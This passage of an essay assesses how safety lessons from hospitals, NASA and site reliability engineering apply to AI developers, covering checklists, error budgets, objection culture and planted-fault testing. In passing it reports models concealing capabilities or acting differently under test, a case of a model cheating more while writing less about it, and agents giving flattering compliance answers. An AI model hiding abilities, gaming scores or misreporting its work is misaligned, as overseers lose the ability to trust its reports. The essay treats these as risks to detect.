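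Dulac and colleagues also object to how researchers identified these organisations. One definition asks how many times an organisation could have failed catastrophically but did not, and requires an answer in the tens of thousands. Almost any hazardous business could pass by counting every second as an opportunity to fail. Counting only real operations is fairer, but then an AI company has far too few to prove itself. Suppose a company has released 20 major models without a catastrophe. If each release had carried a 14% risk, the chance of such a clean record would be:

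0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05

The record therefore rules out only risks above about 14% per release. By the same reasoning, 10,000 safe carrier landings would rule out a risk above 0.03% per landing.

### Hospitals have already tried to copy them

Hospitals are a useful test of whether these lessons carry over, because they too borrowed them from other industries. When Chassin and Loeb published *High-Reliability Health Care* (2013), they knew of no hospital that had achieved consistent excellence throughout. In *High reliability organizations and healthcare safety outcomes on patients and staff*, Morales, Hilton and colleagues (2026) found 11 studies of hospitals that had applied high-reliability principles, and concluded that the principles were associated with better safety.

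In a group of 32 children's hospitals, serious safety events fell by 32% over three years, but the study had no comparison group. The one study with a comparison group looked at 18 Veterans Administration facilities that adopted the principles early and 121 others. Staff ratings of teamwork, fairness and openness about errors improved slightly more in the early group, though ratings of trust did not. Staff in the early group also reported more safety events. Serious events did not differ between the groups, and less serious harm rose slightly in the early group but fell in the others.

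Morales and colleagues suggest that the rise in reported harm came from better reporting, which is plausible, since psychologically safe nursing teams also report more errors. But if either a rise or a fall can count as success, almost any result would favour the programme. A company that copies the programme would need a measure of harm that doesn't depend on staff reports.

The evidence for culture in particular is a little stronger. Randall, Slovensky and colleagues (2021) found in *The Relationship between High-reliability practice and Hospital-acquired conditions* that serious harm was less common in children's hospitals with better safety-culture scores. Scores for leadership and for high reliability overall had no clear link with harm. The study covered only 25 of the 95 hospitals invited and measured them at a single point in time, so it can't show that a better culture made patients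 safer.

### Is AI too new for the old lessons?

Kroll and colleagues think safety science doesn't have to start again for AI, because AI companies share the ordinary preconditions of disaster, such as constant rush, poor communication and managers who don't want bad news. An example of the last is Silicon Valley Bank, whose own risk model showed that rising interest rates could hurt it. The bank changed the model's assumptions and collapsed about two and a half years later, after rates rose.

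Their best evidence comes from the technology industry. Google and other large platforms use "site reliability engineering" to keep complicated services running. Specialist engineers set limits on failure and can slow down product launches. Their main tool is an error budget. If a service is supposed to be available 99.9% of the time, it may be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once it has used up those minutes, the team can delay new features without arguing the case again. Leaders can usually overrule the delay, but the process is deliberately difficult, and they have to explain their decision in a written review.

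This is a closer precedent than surgery, because the staff and commercial pressures are much like those of AI teams. It shows that a software company can enforce a safety limit. But downtime is easy to measure and quickly costs the company money, whereas a model's tendency to deceive people is harder to measure and less obviously bad for this quarter's revenue. Kroll and colleagues accept that leaders may need outside pressure, such as regulation, when safety and business interests conflict.

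They also warn against treating culture as something a company can install. A company can announce a no-blame policy, but staff will judge it by what happens to the next person who delays a launch. Permission to object isn't enough either. Kroll and colleagues argue that an objection can reliably change the outcome only if the company has agreed in advance to treat that kind of concern as decisive. The error budget is such an agreement for downtime, and Thiokol's engineers had nothing like it before the Challenger launch.

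Stelling and colleagues give four reasons why AI may still need a more proactive approach than older industries: the risk of irreversible harm, fast and unpredictable progress, strong competition, and models that might hide what they can do. Older industries face competition too. Hidden abilities are the most unusual of the four, since a faulty aircraft part doesn't work better during an inspection. Computer security, where attackers hide their work, is a better guide to this problem than surgery. Kroll and colleagues' argument is therefore convincing about how companies fail, but it doesn't show that older methods can detect every way a model might fail.

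### Known errors and new abilities

Much of this disagreement disappears if one separates an AI team's routine steps from its judgements about what a new model can do.

| Task | Do teams know the typical error? | How soon could they find out they were wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a model's reasoning hidden from whatever scores its work | Yes, several companies have made it | Within days, if somebody looks |
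| Review changes to a chatbot's instructions | Yes | Often within hours |
| Test for a danger named in the company's safety framework | Partly | Perhaps only after somebody misuses the model |
| Look for a dangerous ability that nobody has named | No | Perhaps only after serious harm |

The first two tasks resemble counting sponges or checking flight controls, because the step is known, people sometimes miss it, and a colleague can confirm that it was done. A short checklist should help, and experience from hospitals and cockpits suggests how to design it, who should run it and why someone should watch it being used.

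Looking for dangers that nobody has identified yet is closer to the Challenger decision, in which people had to judge a risk outside their experience. A checklist can require the team to record who looked, how long they looked and who can stop the release, but it can't identify the dangers for them. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 published frameworks from AI companies and found this to be one of the weakest areas. Most frameworks scored close to zero for commitments to identify previously unknown risks. The scores measure what companies wrote down, so some may do more or less in practice.

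### Which conditions carry over?

People stay silent for much the same reasons everywhere. *Safety in Context* (2025), the National Academies' record of a workshop on AI risk, lists the reasons Edmondson gave: oppressive hierarchies and the fear of seeming incompetent or negative. These don't depend on the technology. Melissa Valentine of Stanford University described data scientists who worked closely with users but had less power than others on their team, and had to give up data practices they thought important.

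AI engineers usually have days to raise a doubt and can put it in writing, while a nurse may have seconds. Experts in demand can also change employers more easily than many nurses can. But their evidence is often less clear than a missing surgical sponge, and they may have valuable shares to lose. We can safely infer that punishing objections will make AI staff quieter. It is much less certain that more objections would make models safer, because researchers haven't clearly shown that speaking up makes patients safer even in hospitals.

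Trust in leaders probably works in a similar way. The trial in which managers held one-to-one meetings took place in a company, which is closer to an AI developer's setting than an operating room is. But a surgeon is in the room when a nurse objects, while the person who decides on an AI launch may be several levels above an engineer who has doubts. The engineer may trust their manager completely and still have no way to reach that person.

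AI companies therefore need a formal way to raise concerns with leaders more than a surgical team does. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI 90% for having a safety advisory group that reviews evidence and makes recommendations to leaders. But they gave seven of the 12 companies they assessed 10% or less for having someone whose job is to challenge management's decisions.

Performance standards are harder to transfer. A surgical team can check its sponge count against the correct number, but an AI company has to decide for itself how much risk is too much. All 12 frameworks scored below 25% for defining this, often because they used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a way to measure them. Some companies also judged a model's risk against what competitors had already released. If every company does this, standards could slip across the industry, much as NASA's did with each successful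 flight.

Most of the frameworks did better on procedure, and ten of the 12 scored at least 50% for explaining how the company decides whether to go ahead. A clear procedure helps, but it won't hold back a dangerous model if nobody has defined "dangerous". Hospitals and NASA show that a team should agree on its stopping point before it is under pressure, and that general lesson carries over well. But AI companies can't borrow the actual stopping points and will have to work them out largely for themselves.

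Staff also have to believe that the standard does some good. Engineers who have sat through tests that never found anything may assume the next safety rule is just for show, and look for ways around it. Surgeons who found the checklist pointless did much the same, but the problem is harder for an AI company, which can't easily show staff that a precaution against a future danger works, because the danger hasn't arrived. It can at least remove rules that only protect the company from blame, so that staff have more reason to respect the rest.

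A security mindset carries over most directly, because AI companies build software and face real attackers. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to check for this mindset by asking whether a company actively looks for hidden faults before they cause an incident, as well as whether it has safety policies. Whether the habit can be spread through a whole company is unproven in AI, as it is in other fields. Testers also face a new difficulty if a model can recognise a test and behave differently during it.

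### When an AI agent does the checking

An AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, can write code, test it and fill in the safety questionnaire. This should greatly reduce the slips that checklists were invented to prevent, since an agent can run the same check on every change without getting tired. But a surgical checklist also informs the team, because everyone in the room hears the answer when a nurse asks the surgeon about blood loss. If an agent completes the form alone, team members may not have the same understanding of the risk, even if the record is perfect.

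*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) makes the case for using people and AI together, because the combination fails only when both miss the same hazard. Suppose a human reviewer misses 20% of faults and an AI reviewer misses 10%. If their errors are unrelated, the share that both miss is:

0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02

That would be an excellent result, but people may not stay so careful. At the National Academies workshop, David Bates of Harvard worried that people would watch AI less closely as it became more accurate. If the human reviewer relaxes and misses 70% of the faults that the AI overlooks, the combined figure rises from 2% to 7%, which is still better than the human alone. To keep the two checks separate, the person could write down their findings before seeing the agent's.

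Using several agents doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) presents a system in which agents vote on each step as an example of deference to expertise. But deference to expertise means listening to whoever knows most, and a majority vote can overrule that person. Agents built on the same model may also share its blind spots, so five of them could agree on the same mistake. *The Six Sigma Agent* also warns that high reliability may lead people to rely too much on the system, and that human oversight remains essential.

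Human oversight of automated work requires people who still know the work. Valentine cited a study in which fewer people had the experience to see when and how to step in as their team automated more of its tasks. Kroll and colleagues add that the remaining human can end up taking the blame for a failure they had little chance of preventing. They give the example of the safety driver charged after an Uber self-driving car killed someone in 2018. An engineer who has to approve thousands of lines of an agent's code in an afternoon is in a similar position.

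An agent doesn't solve the problem of speaking up either. It has no career to protect, but its training may have rewarded answers that look good to whoever scores them. In Google's accidental experiment, the model wrote less about cheating while cheating more. A company should therefore treat an agent's "yes" on a questionnaire as reported compliance and compare it with independent records of what the agent did, taken from a system that the agent can't edit. Such records are often easier to collect than operating-room video because software can log every command.

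### Measures that don't need a disaster

An AI company could use these records to measure fidelity directly. Each month, someone outside the team could compare 50 randomly chosen checks with the logs.

The company could also plant faults on purpose. Kroll and colleagues describe "chaos engineering", in which operators deliberately break parts of a running service to see whether it recovers. An AI team could use a safe copy of a training run and, for example, secretly let the scoring system see the model's reasoning. Suppose reviewers catch 30 of 40 planted faults, or 75%. With so few faults, the true rate could be anywhere from about 60% to 86%, but that is far more informative than a form saying that review took place. If the reviewers find 15 real faults over the same period, and real faults are no harder to spot, the team can estimate how many there were:

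15 ÷ 0.75 = 20

About five real faults would remain. The estimate will be too low if the planted faults are easier to find than real ones, so the people who plant them should copy errors that have escaped notice.

Planted faults could also test whether culture matters. A company could keep the same checklist for every team and randomly choose which teams' leaders start asking for objections and responding to them. If the claim about culture is right, those teams should catch more of the faults and get them fixed. To detect a rise in the catch rate from 60% to 80%, the company would need about 80 planted faults in each group, compared with the hundreds of thousands of operations that the same formula gave for Ontario. It would need somewhat more than 80 because faults within one team aren't independent, but a large developer could still run the test in months.

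The company could also track the share of objections that changed a decision. If the share is close to zero, either the objections are poor or nobody is listening, and an independent reviewer could look at a sample to find out which. If it is close to 100%, staff may be raising only the objections they are sure will succeed.

Managers should not base bonuses on any of these figures. Cristina Banks of the University of California, Berkeley, told the National Academies workshop that rewarding people for having no accidents can encourage them not to report any. Similarly, a team rewarded for catching planted faults would have a reason to find out beforehand where they were.

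Planted faults can't show whether a team would recognise an entirely new danger, because somebody has to think of the fault first. But a company can give its experts feedback on their judgement. Before testing a model, the experts could write down what they think it can do and how confident they are, then compare those forecasts with the test results and with what users discover over the following months. A team that is repeatedly surprised by new abilities should leave a wider safety margin before the next release.
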